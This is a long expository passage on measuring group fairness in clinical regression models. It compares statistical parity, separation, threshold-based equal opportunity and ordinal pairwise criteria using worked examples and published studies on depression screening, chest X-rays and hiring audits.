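In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) use the parity gap to check whether their models reproduce a known difference between groups, rather than treating zero as the goal. The models predict which of 19,430 new mothers at a Los Angeles hospital would screen positive for depression. Racial and ethnic minority patients were more likely to screen positive than non-Hispanic White patients, with odds ratios of 1.47 on one questionnaire and 1.38 on the other. The models also predicted a positive screen more often for minority patients, by 23.8 percentage points on average.

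Reweighting the training data cut the gap to 2.2 points, which would be a success under statistical parity. But the original models' miss rate had been 18.4 percentage points lower for minority patients than for White patients, and this advantage also disappeared. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighting may bring back bias against minority patients.

They checked the direction of the gap, but its size also matters. An odds ratio of 1.47 corresponds to a difference in prevalence of at most about 10 percentage points, whatever the underlying rate. The models' gap was 24 points, which suggests that they exaggerated a real difference, although the two figures may average over the minority groups differently. Comparing a parity gap with the expected difference is more useful than comparing it with zero.

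### When parity can be defended

The strongest argument for statistical parity is that it does not depend on recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of fairness measures, describes parity as suitable when biased or flawed measurement makes the outcome labels untrustworthy.

Suppose that groups A and B are equally ill, with an average severity of 50, but that group B gets fewer tests and its records show an average of 40. A model trained on these records will reproduce the error. Comparing its predictions with the records won't reveal the error, because both are 10 points too low for group B. The 10-point parity gap at least gives the clinic a reason to investigate.

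Parity also has the practical advantage that a hospital can check it before outcomes are known. The back surgery models predict disability a year after the operation, so a hospital that starts using one could compare the predictions for two groups within weeks, but would have to wait much longer to calculate any errors.

However, the clinic would see the same 10-point gap if group B really were less ill. Forcing the gap to zero is justified only if the groups' true values have the same distribution. This holds even if injustice caused the difference between them. If poor housing and dangerous work have made group A more ill, lowering its predictions would add under-diagnosis to the harm.

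The patients in the data must also be comparable. Two groups may be equally healthy in the population but differ in the clinic, for example if members of one group see a doctor only when they are very ill. The predictions for them should then differ.

Even if the groups are equally ill, the repair has to change the right predictions. In the example with missing tests, the repair that changes the predictions least brings both groups to an average of 45. This leaves group B's predictions 5 points too low and makes group A's, which were correct, 5 points too low as well. The formula minimises the distance from the original predictions, which were learned from the faulty records. A correct repair would raise group B's predictions by 10 points and leave group A's unchanged, but the clinic needs evidence about which group's records are wrong to know this.

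A weaker requirement, conditional statistical parity, allows for legitimate reasons why predictions differ. It compares only patients who have the same value of some accepted factor L, such as age:

P(prediction ≥ z | L, group A) = P(prediction ≥ z | L, group B) for every value z

In the original example, suppose that severity averages 55 among older patients and 35 among younger ones in both groups. If 75% of group A and 25% of group B are older, the groups average 50 and 40, and age accounts for the whole difference. A perfect predictor still fails ordinary parity, but it satisfies conditional parity if severity has the same distribution in both groups within each age category.

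Deciding which factors are legitimate is difficult. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) allows an attribute to justify a difference only if it is not merely a proxy for the protected attribute. Age will often pass this test in medicine. The number of previous specialist visits is more doubtful, because it may indicate how ill someone is but also depends on who gets referred. Comparing only patients with equal numbers of visits could therefore hide the unequal care that the clinic was looking for.

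Leaving out a relevant factor causes the opposite problem, because a real difference in illness then looks like unfairness. The most important factor is how ill the patient really is. If L is this true severity, conditional parity becomes separation, and the clinic again needs outcomes it can trust.

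## What becomes of equal opportunity when there is no positive class?

Equal opportunity compares only patients who truly belong to the positive class, and a severity score from 0 to 100 has no such class. The closest equivalent is to compare patients who have the same true score, and to repeat the comparison at every score. This is separation, which for a continuous outcome requires:

P(prediction ≥ z | true value = y, group A) = P(prediction ≥ z | true value = y, group B) for every z and y

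Separation requires, for example, that among patients with a true severity of 60, equal shares of both groups have predictions of 50 or more, of 55 or more, and so on. A perfect predictor satisfies this requirement because it predicts 60 for everyone whose true severity is 60. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, prefer separation to statistical parity partly for this reason.

Equalised odds has no settled meaning for regression. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports finding no counterpart for regression, and defines one by comparing a measure of model performance between groups. This requirement differs from the original equalised odds. If the measure is the average size of the errors, two groups can have the same average even though the model overestimates everyone in one and underestimates everyone in the other.

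### Too few patients with the same true value

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each group and records severity to one decimal place, and that severity follows the bell curves used earlier (means of 50 and 40, standard deviation of 15). About two patients in group A and one in group B will have a true severity of 60.0, which is too few to compare the two groups' distributions of predictions at that severity.

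The simplest workaround is to sort patients into bins by true severity and compare the groups within each bin. The bin from 50 to 60 has about 248 patients from group A and 161 from group B. The bin from 80 to 90 has only 19 and 3, so the comparison is least reliable for the most severely ill.

Wider severity bins hold more patients, but the groups can differ more in average severity within each bin. Among everyone at 50 or above, true severity averages 62 in group A and 59 in group B, so even a perfect predictor shows a gap of 3 points that doesn't come from prediction error. In the bin from 50 to 60, that gap is only 0.4 points.

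With only two bins, ill and healthy, the comparison becomes equal opportunity again, and the false gap becomes a difference in missed cases. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) gives an example from testing in which everyone is above the cut-off and should pass. In one group, 80% of people are one unit above it and 20% are two units above. In the other group, the shares are reversed. In both groups, the test wrongly fails 16% of people at one unit and 2% at two units. But it fails 13% of the first group and 5% of the second, because more of the first group are near the cut-off. A model can therefore satisfy separation on the full scale and still fail equal opportunity.

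Once the outcome and the predictions are in bins, departure from separation can be measured by counting. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much a prediction adds to what the true value already reveals about a person's group. It is zero exactly when separation holds. Xu's counting method works only for discrete outcomes, and continuous ones often need a further model of the probability densities. Even a discrete clinical scale can have too many values for counting. The PHQ-8 has 25 possible totals, so the 107 people in the depression study by Chakraborty and colleagues average about two women and two men per total.

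Another shortcut is to compare only the groups' average predictions at each true value, for example by fitting a straight line to each group. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) shows that if all the variables are jointly normal, a linear predictor satisfies separation when its covariance with the protected attribute, given the true value, is zero. Without joint normality, a model can have equal averages and still make much more scattered predictions for one group.

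### Guessing the group from the prediction

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, found a way to avoid estimating the distributions themselves. If separation holds, a patient's prediction gives no further clue to the patient's group once we know the true value. Their method tests this with two additional classifiers:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a patient belongs to group B from the true value alone.
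2. Train another to estimate it from the true value and the model's prediction together.
3. For each patient, convert both probabilities to odds, and divide the odds from step 2 by the odds from step 1.
4. Average the results over all patients.

By Bayes' theorem, the number from step 3 estimates a ratio of densities:

P(prediction | true value, group B) / P(prediction | true value, group A)

Suppose a patient has a true severity of 60 and a prediction of 52. The classifiers estimate the probability that the patient is in group B as 34% from severity alone and 37% from severity and the prediction together. The corresponding odds are 0.515 and 0.587. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.14, so at this severity a prediction of 52 is 1.14 times as likely in group B as in group A. Separation holds if this ratio is 1 for every patient.

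A single patient whose ratio has a tiny denominator can dominate the average. Steinberg and colleagues therefore offer an alternative, which uses the same classifiers to estimate conditional mutual information, scaled from 0 (separation holds) to 1 (the true value and prediction together fully determine the group). They found this measure more stable. Xi and Yu extend it to continuous protected attributes such as age.

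Steinberg and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated datasets of 1,000 people:

| Simulated difference between groups | Average ratio | Scaled mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | −0.01 |
| Predictions shifted in one group | 9.71 | 0.89 |
| True values shifted in one group | 6.36 | 0.84 |
| Predictions more scattered in one group | 1.73 | 0.32 |

The slightly negative value is an estimation artefact. The bottom row is the most useful result, because a comparison of average predictions would miss this difference. However, the measures depend on the quality of the additional classifiers. If these classifiers cannot tell the groups apart, either the model satisfies separation or the classifiers are poor, and Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which.

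### Do the methods agree?

If two methods estimate the same property, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, checked this by training 22 models on each of three datasets. They measured separation with the density ratio from Steinberg and colleagues and with a method for equalised odds by Mary and colleagues (2019), then correlated the results across the 22 models:

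| Predicted quantity | Protected attribute | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades | Race | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Violent crime in American communities | Race | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Insurance costs | Gender | −0.31 | −0.17 |

The methods agreed well on grades and moderately on crime. They showed no significant agreement on insurance costs, so a developer choosing the fairest of the 22 models could have picked a different one with each method.

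The density ratio may be part of the problem. Almajed and colleagues also compared four methods for measuring statistical parity. Two that do not use density ratios correlated with each other at 0.91 or higher on every dataset, while the density-ratio method correlated with the others at only 0.25 to 0.47 on insurance costs. They did not test the more stable version based on mutual information. The insurance models may also have barely differed in fairness, which would make the rankings mostly noise. None of the datasets is clinical, but the study is reason enough not to trust a single estimate of separation. Almajed and colleagues recommend using several measures.

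### A gap that the best prediction cannot avoid

Even with better estimates, the most accurate prediction possible would usually violate separation when one group is sicker than the other.

Suppose a clinic cannot observe true severity and relies on a blood marker, which equals true severity plus random noise. The noise has the same distribution in groups A and B. True severity follows a bell curve in each group, with means m_A and m_B and equal variance. Let r be the share of the variance in severity that the marker explains within each group.

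A very high marker value is probably due partly to severe illness and partly to noise. The best prediction therefore lies between the marker and the average for the patient's group:

best prediction = r × marker + (1 − r) × group mean

This prediction is calibrated within groups. Among patients in either group with a prediction of 55, true severity averages 55.

Now take patients who all have the same true severity y. Their markers average y, because the noise averages zero. Their predictions therefore average:

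- r × y + (1 − r) × m_A in group A
- r × y + (1 − r) × m_B in group B

The gap between the two is (1 − r)(m_A − m_B), which is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points if the means are 50 and 40 and r = 0.6. Patients with a true severity of 60 then get an average prediction of 56 in group A and 52 in group B. Both averages are too low, but group B's is further off because its predictions are pulled towards a lower mean.

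The gap shrinks as the marker becomes more informative. At r = 0, the marker carries no information, so the model predicts the group mean for every patient and the gap is the full 10 points. At r = 0.9, the gap is 1 point. For a given r, the gap is the same at every true severity, so comparing only ill patients, by analogy with equal opportunity, doesn't reduce it.

The 4-point gap comes to only about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale of Steinberg and colleagues. A clinician would want to know which group has the lower predictions and by how many points, but can't tell either from that number.

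### One rule for both groups

The clinic can close this gap by ignoring group membership and using the average of the two group means, 45, for everyone:

common prediction = 0.6 × marker + 0.4 × 45

Patients with equal severity have the same distribution of markers in both groups, so they now have the same distribution of predictions, and separation holds. But the average prediction is 48 in group A, where true severity averages 50, and 42 in group B, where it averages 40. The rule underestimates group A by 2 points and overestimates group B by 2. (An ordinary regression fitted to both groups together, with equal numbers in each, gives nearly the same rule, with errors of 1.9 points.)

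Using the raw marker as the prediction would also satisfy separation, and its average error is zero in both groups. The disadvantage is that its high values are too high and its low values too low:

| | Best prediction for each group | Common rule | Raw marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups at equal true severity | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean signed error, group A | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Mean signed error, group B | 0 | +2 | 0 |
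| Average true severity at a prediction of 70, group A | 70 | 72 | 62 |
| Average true severity at a prediction of 70, group B | 70 | 68 | 58 |
| Root-mean-square error | 9.5 | 9.7 | 12.2 |

Separation is therefore compatible with a mean signed error of zero in both groups, but here it rules out calibration within groups. The common rule loses only a little accuracy, but some loss is unavoidable. Xu proves a general version of this for cases like the example, where the marker is related to group only through the outcome and the groups' outcomes overlap. In such cases, no predictor that satisfies separation can be more informative about the outcome than the best predictor that ignores group.

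### From impossibility theorems to Kelley's paradox

The same conflict is well known for classifiers. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the modern debate to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both statements could be true. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that calibration within groups and equal error rates are compatible only when the groups reoffend equally often or the score is a perfect predictor. Chouldechova proved a related result.

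*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) states the conflict for variables of any type, including continuous outcomes. The normal example adds the size of the conflict, (1 − r)(m_A − m_B), which is zero when r = 1 or the means are equal. The theorem for classifiers has the same two exceptions.

Equal opportunity alone avoids the two-class form of the theorem because it sets no requirement for healthy people. As del Barrio and colleagues point out, a classifier can have equal true positive rates and equally reliable flags in both groups, provided its false positive rates differ. In the normal example, a regression model cannot avoid the theorem this way, because the gap is 4 points for both ill and healthy people.

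In practice, ordinary training tends to favour calibration over separation. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves that minimising prediction error leads to approximate calibration for any group that the model's inputs identify well enough. Steinberg and colleagues saw the same pattern in data on violent crime. Their most accurate model nearly satisfied sufficiency but predicted more crime in majority-Black communities than in others with the same actual crime rate. When they penalised that gap, separation improved, but errors grew and sufficiency no longer held. In medicine, *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on predicting when clinical events will happen, warns that a model may have to under- or overpredict one group's risk to achieve equal error rates.

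Educational testing met the problem much earlier. In 1947 Kelley published a formula for estimating a pupil's true ability from a test score, which Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, give as:

estimated true score = (1 − reliability) × average score + reliability × pupil's score

This has the same form as the clinic's best prediction, with reliability in place of r. If the average comes from the pupil's own group, a pupil from a lower-scoring group gets a lower estimate than a pupil from a higher-scoring group with the same test score. This is known as Kelley's paradox. The adjustment makes estimates more accurate on average, but it discounts a pupil's good result because of their group.

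The paradox can also mislead researchers who follow people over time. *What happens to bright 5 year olds from poor backgrounds* (2023) criticises an earlier comparison of equally high-achieving rich and poor pupils because it did not adjust for the paradox. Suppose a clinical study selected patients with a marker of 70 from both groups and tested them again. Even if nobody's health had changed, the second marker would average 62 in group A and 58 in group B. A researcher could mistake this difference for faster recovery in group B.

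Borsboom and colleagues describe how the two ways of comparing groups can lead to opposite conclusions about test bias. A formula fitted to a higher-scoring majority often predicts better later performance for minority candidates than they achieve, so some researchers conclude that the test favours the minority. But in the same data, minority candidates may have lower test scores than majority candidates with equal later performance, which suggests that the test is biased against the minority.

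### Which gap matters to a patient?

A patient in group B with a true severity of 60 could reasonably object to the group-specific prediction. It averages 52 for patients like her and 56 for equally ill patients in group A, because other people in her group are healthier. If a low prediction delays treatment, she is harmed because of other people's health. Audits that compare how often chest X-ray models miss disease in different groups reflect the same concern, since they start from patients who are truly ill.

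Borsboom and colleagues defend this position for psychological tests. They consider it unreasonable to call a test unbiased if equally able people can expect different scores because of their ethnic background. They also point out that calibration depends on which later outcome researchers choose and when they measure it. When groups differ in ability, adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group can make a test predict equally well for both groups without making it fairer.

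The argument for calibration is that a doctor sees a patient's prediction but not the true severity. Under the common rule, patients with a prediction of 55 have an average true severity of 57 in group A and 53 in group B. If she treats them alike, she under-treats group A and over-treats group B. Equal predictions for equally ill patients do not help her correct this unless she knows how far off the rule is for each group.

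Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, make a stronger objection to separation. They argue that in most applications, the facts a model uses come before the outcome and help to cause it. For example, the disability score a year after back surgery depends partly on what the surgeon knows beforehand and partly on later events that nobody can foresee.

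Suppose that the known facts explain 60% of the variance in later severity, and that patients with the same facts have the same prospects in both groups. The best forecast then doesn't need group membership, and it is calibrated. It still violates separation by 4 points, because among patients who end up at 60, forecasts averaged 56 in group A and 52 in group B. Patients in group B start with lower forecasts on average, so those who end up at 60 have exceeded their forecasts by more.

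Restoring separation would mean giving different forecasts to patients who differ only in group. One rule that restores it forecasts a severity of 58 for a patient in group A and 62 for a patient in group B, although both have the same known facts and an expected severity of 60. Baer and colleagues show that their rule for achieving separation must also add random noise to one group's predictions if the known facts predict outcomes better in that group.

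They also answer the argument that separation at least permits a perfect predictor. Where outcomes depend partly on chance, no perfect predictor exists, and the best possible forecast fails separation. They propose comparing patients who have the same expected outcome, given all the information the model could use, instead of the same actual outcome. This avoids penalising a forecast for the effects of chance, but it requires knowing the true expected outcome, which is usually impossible.

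These arguments are stronger for some clinical models than for others. An estimate of kidney function or bone age describes the patient's present condition, and it often relies on evidence affected by that condition, such as the level of creatinine in the blood for kidney function. Two patients whose kidneys work equally well can reasonably expect similar estimates, so a gap at equal true values deserves serious attention, though it still has to be weighed against calibration because doctors act on the estimate. Separation is much harder to defend for a forecast, because patients with the same eventual outcome may have had quite different prospects when the doctor made the decision.

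In either case, a gap at equal true severity does not prove that a model is faulty. With r = 0.6 and means 10 points apart, the best possible prediction has a gap of 4 points, so an auditor should expect to measure a gap of 4 in a calibrated model. A gap of 8 would suggest a further problem. The formula assumes reliable outcomes and normal distributions with equal variances, so on real data it gives only a rough benchmark.

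Better information reduces the drawbacks of both the best prediction and the common rule. If a second blood test raised r from 0.6 to 0.9, the gap at equal severity would fall from 4 points to 1 under the best prediction, and the common rule's average error in each group would fall from 2 points to half a point.

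## Does cutting the prediction at a clinical threshold solve the problem?

Equal opportunity requires a positive class, which regression models lack. The simplest way to create one is to choose a decision threshold, the predicted value at which care changes, and use it to turn every true and predicted score into a yes or a no. The clinic can then apply statistical parity and equal opportunity. This suits some clinical decisions well, but the size of the gap between groups depends heavily on the threshold.

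### When one threshold is enough

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a critique of fairness measures for hiring scores, recommends treating a score as a yes-or-no prediction if a known threshold will be applied to it. Under the fire departments' lung function standard, for example, an applicant at 69% of predicted and one at 40% both fall below the 70% limit and can both lose the job, so the distance from the limit hardly matters.

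Equal opportunity is also appropriate only when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, which is why Nakamoto and colleagues chose it for kidney failure. Cutting the prediction is reasonable when there is one agreed threshold, one action and this balance of harms.

Few clinical regression models meet all these conditions. Veterans' compensation divides lung function into several bands, each with its own payment. The back surgery models have no agreed threshold, and even the definition of success differs between the two operations. Kidney function has a flag at an eGFR of 60, but a patient whose eGFR falls from 55 to 42 is labeled "low" both times, even though the drop calls for investigation.

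### The same error at different thresholds

Suppose true severity has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. The model predicts the right score for everyone in group A and a score 5 points too low for everyone in group B. We count patients as ill if their true score reaches the threshold, and flag them if their predicted score does.

| Threshold | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B | Parity gap (percentage points) | Ill patients flagged in group B | Equal opportunity gap (percentage points) |
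|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.7% | 95.2% | 2.5 | 97.4% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 36.9% | 13.1 | 73.9% | 26.1 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.3 | 43.1% | 56.9 |

The model flags every ill patient in group A, so the last column is the share of group B's ill patients whom it misses. Moving the threshold from 50 to 80 shrinks the parity gap to a tenth of its size and more than doubles the equal opportunity gap, even though the error is 5 points throughout.

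Both gaps come from the same patients, those in group B whose true score is less than 5 points above the threshold. Out of every 1,000 patients in the group, this is 131 at a threshold of 50 and 13 at a threshold of 80. Statistical parity divides this count by all 1,000 patients, while equal opportunity divides it by the number who are ill, which is 500 at a threshold of 50 and 23 at a threshold of 80.

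The choice between a difference and a ratio matters as much. The statistical parity ratio is 0.74 at a threshold of 50 and 0.43 at 80, so by this version of parity the higher threshold looks worse. (The ratio equals the share of ill patients flagged in group B, because the groups are equally ill and the model flags no healthy patients.)

A cut-off affects the most people when many scores lie close to it, and this is also true for errors unrelated to group. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) measured how often a CV's label changed when language models scored it repeatedly, using every cut-off from 5 to 95. For the least consistent model, the rate peaked at 6.0% of labels. For two of the other models, it was at most 1.0% at cut-offs with few scores nearby.

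If the model's predictions for group B were instead 5 points too high, the equal opportunity gap would be zero at every threshold, because the model would flag every ill patient in both groups. At a threshold of 50, it would also flag 131 healthy patients per 1,000 in group B.

Once predictions are cut at a threshold, an error counts only if the prediction and the true value fall on opposite sides of it. At a threshold of 50, a patient with a true severity of 79 and a prediction of 51 counts as correctly flagged, despite an error of 28 points. A patient with a true severity of 50 and a prediction of 49 counts as missed, although the error is one point.

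### Ranking and thresholds in 117 X-ray models

A shared threshold can produce unequal errors even when a model ranks patients equally well in every group. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in chest X-ray classifiers. They trained 117 simple classifiers, one for each combination of nine publicly available image models and 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures. Each classifier had one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of the images with the finding in a validation set.

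They measured ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random image with the finding gets a higher score than a random image without it, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. Two American hospitals had recorded patients' race:

| Race differences within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR data | CheXpert data |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
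| Models with a significant difference in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positives per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |

Chance alone would produce a median gap of about 4 false positives per 100 in the first hospital and 3 in the second. Pretraining the image models on racially balanced data did not remove the difference.

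Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. In the first hospital, the same group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among its patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13 in 100 images without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients, and 28 in 100 for White patients. They detected the finding in 50 and 70 of every 100 images that had it, respectively. Lotfinia and colleagues explain that if one group's scores are higher overall, a shared threshold flags more of both its healthy and its ill patients. They suggest checking the threshold in each group before retraining a model, although they did not test any such correction.

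The zeros are weaker evidence of equal ranking than they appear. In the first hospital, the median AUROC difference was 0.060, but a difference had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for the number of tests. When noise equal to half the scores' standard deviation was deliberately added to one group's scores, the test detected the resulting difference in ranking only 25% of the time. Ranking also differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the models, so the pattern doesn't hold for every attribute.

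Error rates can also differ between groups at the threshold when the scores are right. In the blood marker example, with mean severities of 50 and 40, the best group-specific prediction is calibrated in both groups. At a threshold of 50, it still flags 22% of healthy patients in group A and 7% in group B, and it detects 78% of ill patients in group A and 55% in group B. The X-ray models could show the same pattern because the groups' patients differ in how ill they are.

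A regression model can rank patients well and still make large errors. In the example with predictions 5 points too low, the correlation between predicted and true scores is 1 in both groups, so the model ranks the patients within each group perfectly. It still misses 57% of the most severely ill patients in group B.

Changing the threshold for one group works less well for a regression model than for a classifier. Lowering group B's threshold from 50 to 45 would correct the flags, but a doctor who used the prediction to choose a drug dose would still see a value 5 points too low. Adding 5 points to group B's predictions would correct every use. A clinic can find this correction by comparing predictions with measured values, which a classifier's yes-or-no outcomes do not allow.

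### Parity at the median

Regulators have also had to decide what to do with scores that have no official cut-off. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion without a recent bias audit, as DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller has judged its enforcement of the law "ineffective".)

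An early draft of the rules compared groups' average scores. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* sets out the method in the final version:

1. Find the median score of all applicants.
2. For each group, calculate the share of applicants who score above it.
3. Divide each group's share by the highest share in any group.

This is statistical parity at a single threshold, which is calculated from the data instead of chosen by the employer. Filippi and colleagues object that groups can match at the median and differ everywhere else, for example when they have the same average but different spreads.

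They found the same problem in data on 77,460 job candidates from a recruitment company. The company had 10 models that scored candidates from 0 to 100, and it used a cut-off of 50. In 3 of 20 combinations of model and protected attribute, a group passed the 80% rule when the scores were cut at the median but failed it at 50. In one other combination, a group failed at the median but passed at 50.

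In medicine, the median is often far from the thresholds used to make decisions. Suppose a model predicts severity exactly for everyone except patients in group B with a true severity of 80 or more, for whom it always predicts 70. Half of each group still has a prediction above 50, so the ratio at the median is 1. At a threshold of 80, the model misses every severely ill patient in group B and none in group A.

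The audit also doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate. One respondent in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that it "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". Statistical parity has this weakness in general, and moving the threshold doesn't fix it.

### Measures that cover every threshold

If a single threshold is arbitrary, we can repeat the comparison at every threshold and summarise the results. Filippi and colleagues vary the threshold so that the proportion of candidates rejected ranges from none to all, and calculate the statistical parity ratio each time. They then report either the average ratio or the share of thresholds at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They suggest 0.8 as the minimum acceptable value for both summaries.

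For candidates of two or more ethnicities, one of the company's models gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratio of average scores | 0.90 |
| Ratio at the median | 0.88 |
| Ratio at 50, the real cut-off | 0.78 |
| Average ratio over all cuts | 0.84 |
| Share of cuts with a ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.66 |

The average passes even though the company's actual cut-off fails, because the average includes many cut-offs the company would never use. The share of cut-offs does indicate a problem here, but not which cut-offs cause it. Both summaries can give some cut-offs more weight than others. If the cut-off in use gets all the weight, the average becomes the ordinary ratio.

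Holistic AI's *Regression*, the manual for a toolkit from the company where Filippi and colleagues work, describes similar summaries based on differences. One is the largest parity gap at any threshold (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance), and another is the average gap over all thresholds (the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1). Values up to 0.1 for the largest gap and 0.075 for the average gap are considered acceptable.

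| Model | Largest parity gap | Average parity gap | Equal opportunity gap at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points too low for everyone in group B | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Predicts 70 for everyone in group B at 80 or more | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

The model that is 5 points too low fails the first limit and passes the second. The other model easily passes both, because severely ill patients make up only 2.3% of the group. Averaging over thresholds therefore gives the least protection to small numbers of very ill patients, who may need it most.

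Becker and colleagues extend the averaging to equal opportunity. They keep a fixed yes-or-no outcome, vary only the cut-off on the predictions, and average the difference in true positive rates over all cut-offs. They do the same for false positive rates. Each cut-off can count equally, or in proportion to how many people score near it.

For the model that is 5 points too low, equal weights work well. The average gap is 0.05 whether we define illness as a true severity of at least 50 or at least 80, which matches the error of 5 points on a 100-point scale. Weighting by the number of people gives 0.09 for the first definition but 0.01 for the second, because few patients score near the top.

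These measures also detect differences that comparisons of ranking miss. On the COMPAS reoffending scores, true positive rates differed between Black and white defendants by 0.16 on average, while the groups' ranking curves differed by only 0.016, which was not statistically significant. This resembles the X-ray result, except that it involves a single model.

A small total gap can still hide a change in which group it favours. When Becker and colleagues removed sex from a credit model, the average gap in true positive rates fell from 0.083 to 0.048. The original gap was almost entirely to women's disadvantage, but the remaining one, which was not significant, mostly favoured them.

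The larger drawback for a clinical regression model is the fixed yes-or-no outcome. Someone still has to decide which true scores count as ill, and, as with wide severity bins, even a perfect predictor can then show a gap between groups.

### Several ordered categories

Clinics often use more than two categories, such as mild, moderate and severe. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, conclude that equal opportunity has no direct equivalent for several classes, because no single class is the positive one. They divide the comparison into diagonal equality, which requires the share of people classified correctly in each true class to be equal across all groups, and off-diagonal equality, which requires the same for each kind of misclassification.

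Their medical example is a triage system that sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency. If it recognises 90% of emergencies in one group and 60% in another, it violates diagonal equality. Diagonal equality doesn't show whether the 40% of emergencies missed in the second group were classed as urgent or routine, so off-diagonal equality has to be checked as well.

They also tested what happens when researchers reduce three classes to two. In data on whether students drop out, remain enrolled or graduate, the groups differed by up to 0.63 in how often a predicted class was correct. A model trained only to separate dropouts from everyone else had a gap of 0.23. Part of the difference arises because the three-class figure is the largest gap for any class, and a single class will often have a smaller one. Still, the comparison shows that a small gap for one class is weak evidence that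 the gaps for the others are small.

Applied to the model that is 5 points too low, with cuts at 50 and 80, diagonal equality gives:

| True severity | Classified correctly in group A | Classified correctly in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (below 50) | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate (50 to below 80) | 100% | 73% |
| Severe (80 or more) | 100% | 43% |

This is more informative than either threshold alone, but the measures of Grazioso and colleagues treat the classes as unordered, so calling a severe case mild counts no more than calling it moderate. Grazioso and colleagues leave continuous outcomes to future work.

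Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2021), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression*, use the order of the categories by comparing pairs of people. Their pairwise version of equal opportunity takes one person from each group and looks at whether the model puts the two in the right order. For two groups it requires:

P(prediction A > prediction B | true A > true B) = P(prediction B > prediction A | true B > true A)

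The formula works equally well for continuous scores and requires no threshold. Reversing the scale leaves the equation unchanged, so a clinic can use it without specifying which outcome is favourable, even though Kleindessner and colleagues assume that a higher category is better for the person who receives it, as it is for job applicants.

In the example, the model always ranks the group A patient higher when that patient is more ill, but it ranks the group B patient higher only 81% of the time when she is more ill. This gap of 19 percentage points would matter for a waiting list, where patients compete for places.

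Kleindessner and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the same value for everyone satisfies their criterion. A model that ranks every patient correctly but predicts 20 points too low in both groups also satisfies it. Neither model would be acceptable for choosing a treatment, because a patient's care depends on her own score as well as her rank.

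## How can harms of under- and over-diagnosis be defined for a continuous prediction?

If a model underestimates how ill a patient is, she may miss treatment she needs, and if it overestimates, she may get treatment she doesn't need. For classifiers, researchers measure these harms by counting wrong answers. A continuous prediction is nearly always wrong by some amount, so counting errors is not enough. The harm depends on the error's direction, its size and where on the scale it falls.

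### Harms as error rates

The definitions that most researchers use for classifiers come from a study of chest X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, 223,648 from Stanford and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and then on all three sets together. The models learned to recognise a list of diseases and also a "no finding" label, which means that none of them is present. For each group, the study calculated two rates:

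- under-diagnosis rate = P(model reports no finding | patient has a finding)
- over-diagnosis rate = P(model reports a finding | patient has no finding)

The under-diagnosis rate is one minus the true positive rate for disease, so equal under-diagnosis rates are the same thing as equal opportunity.

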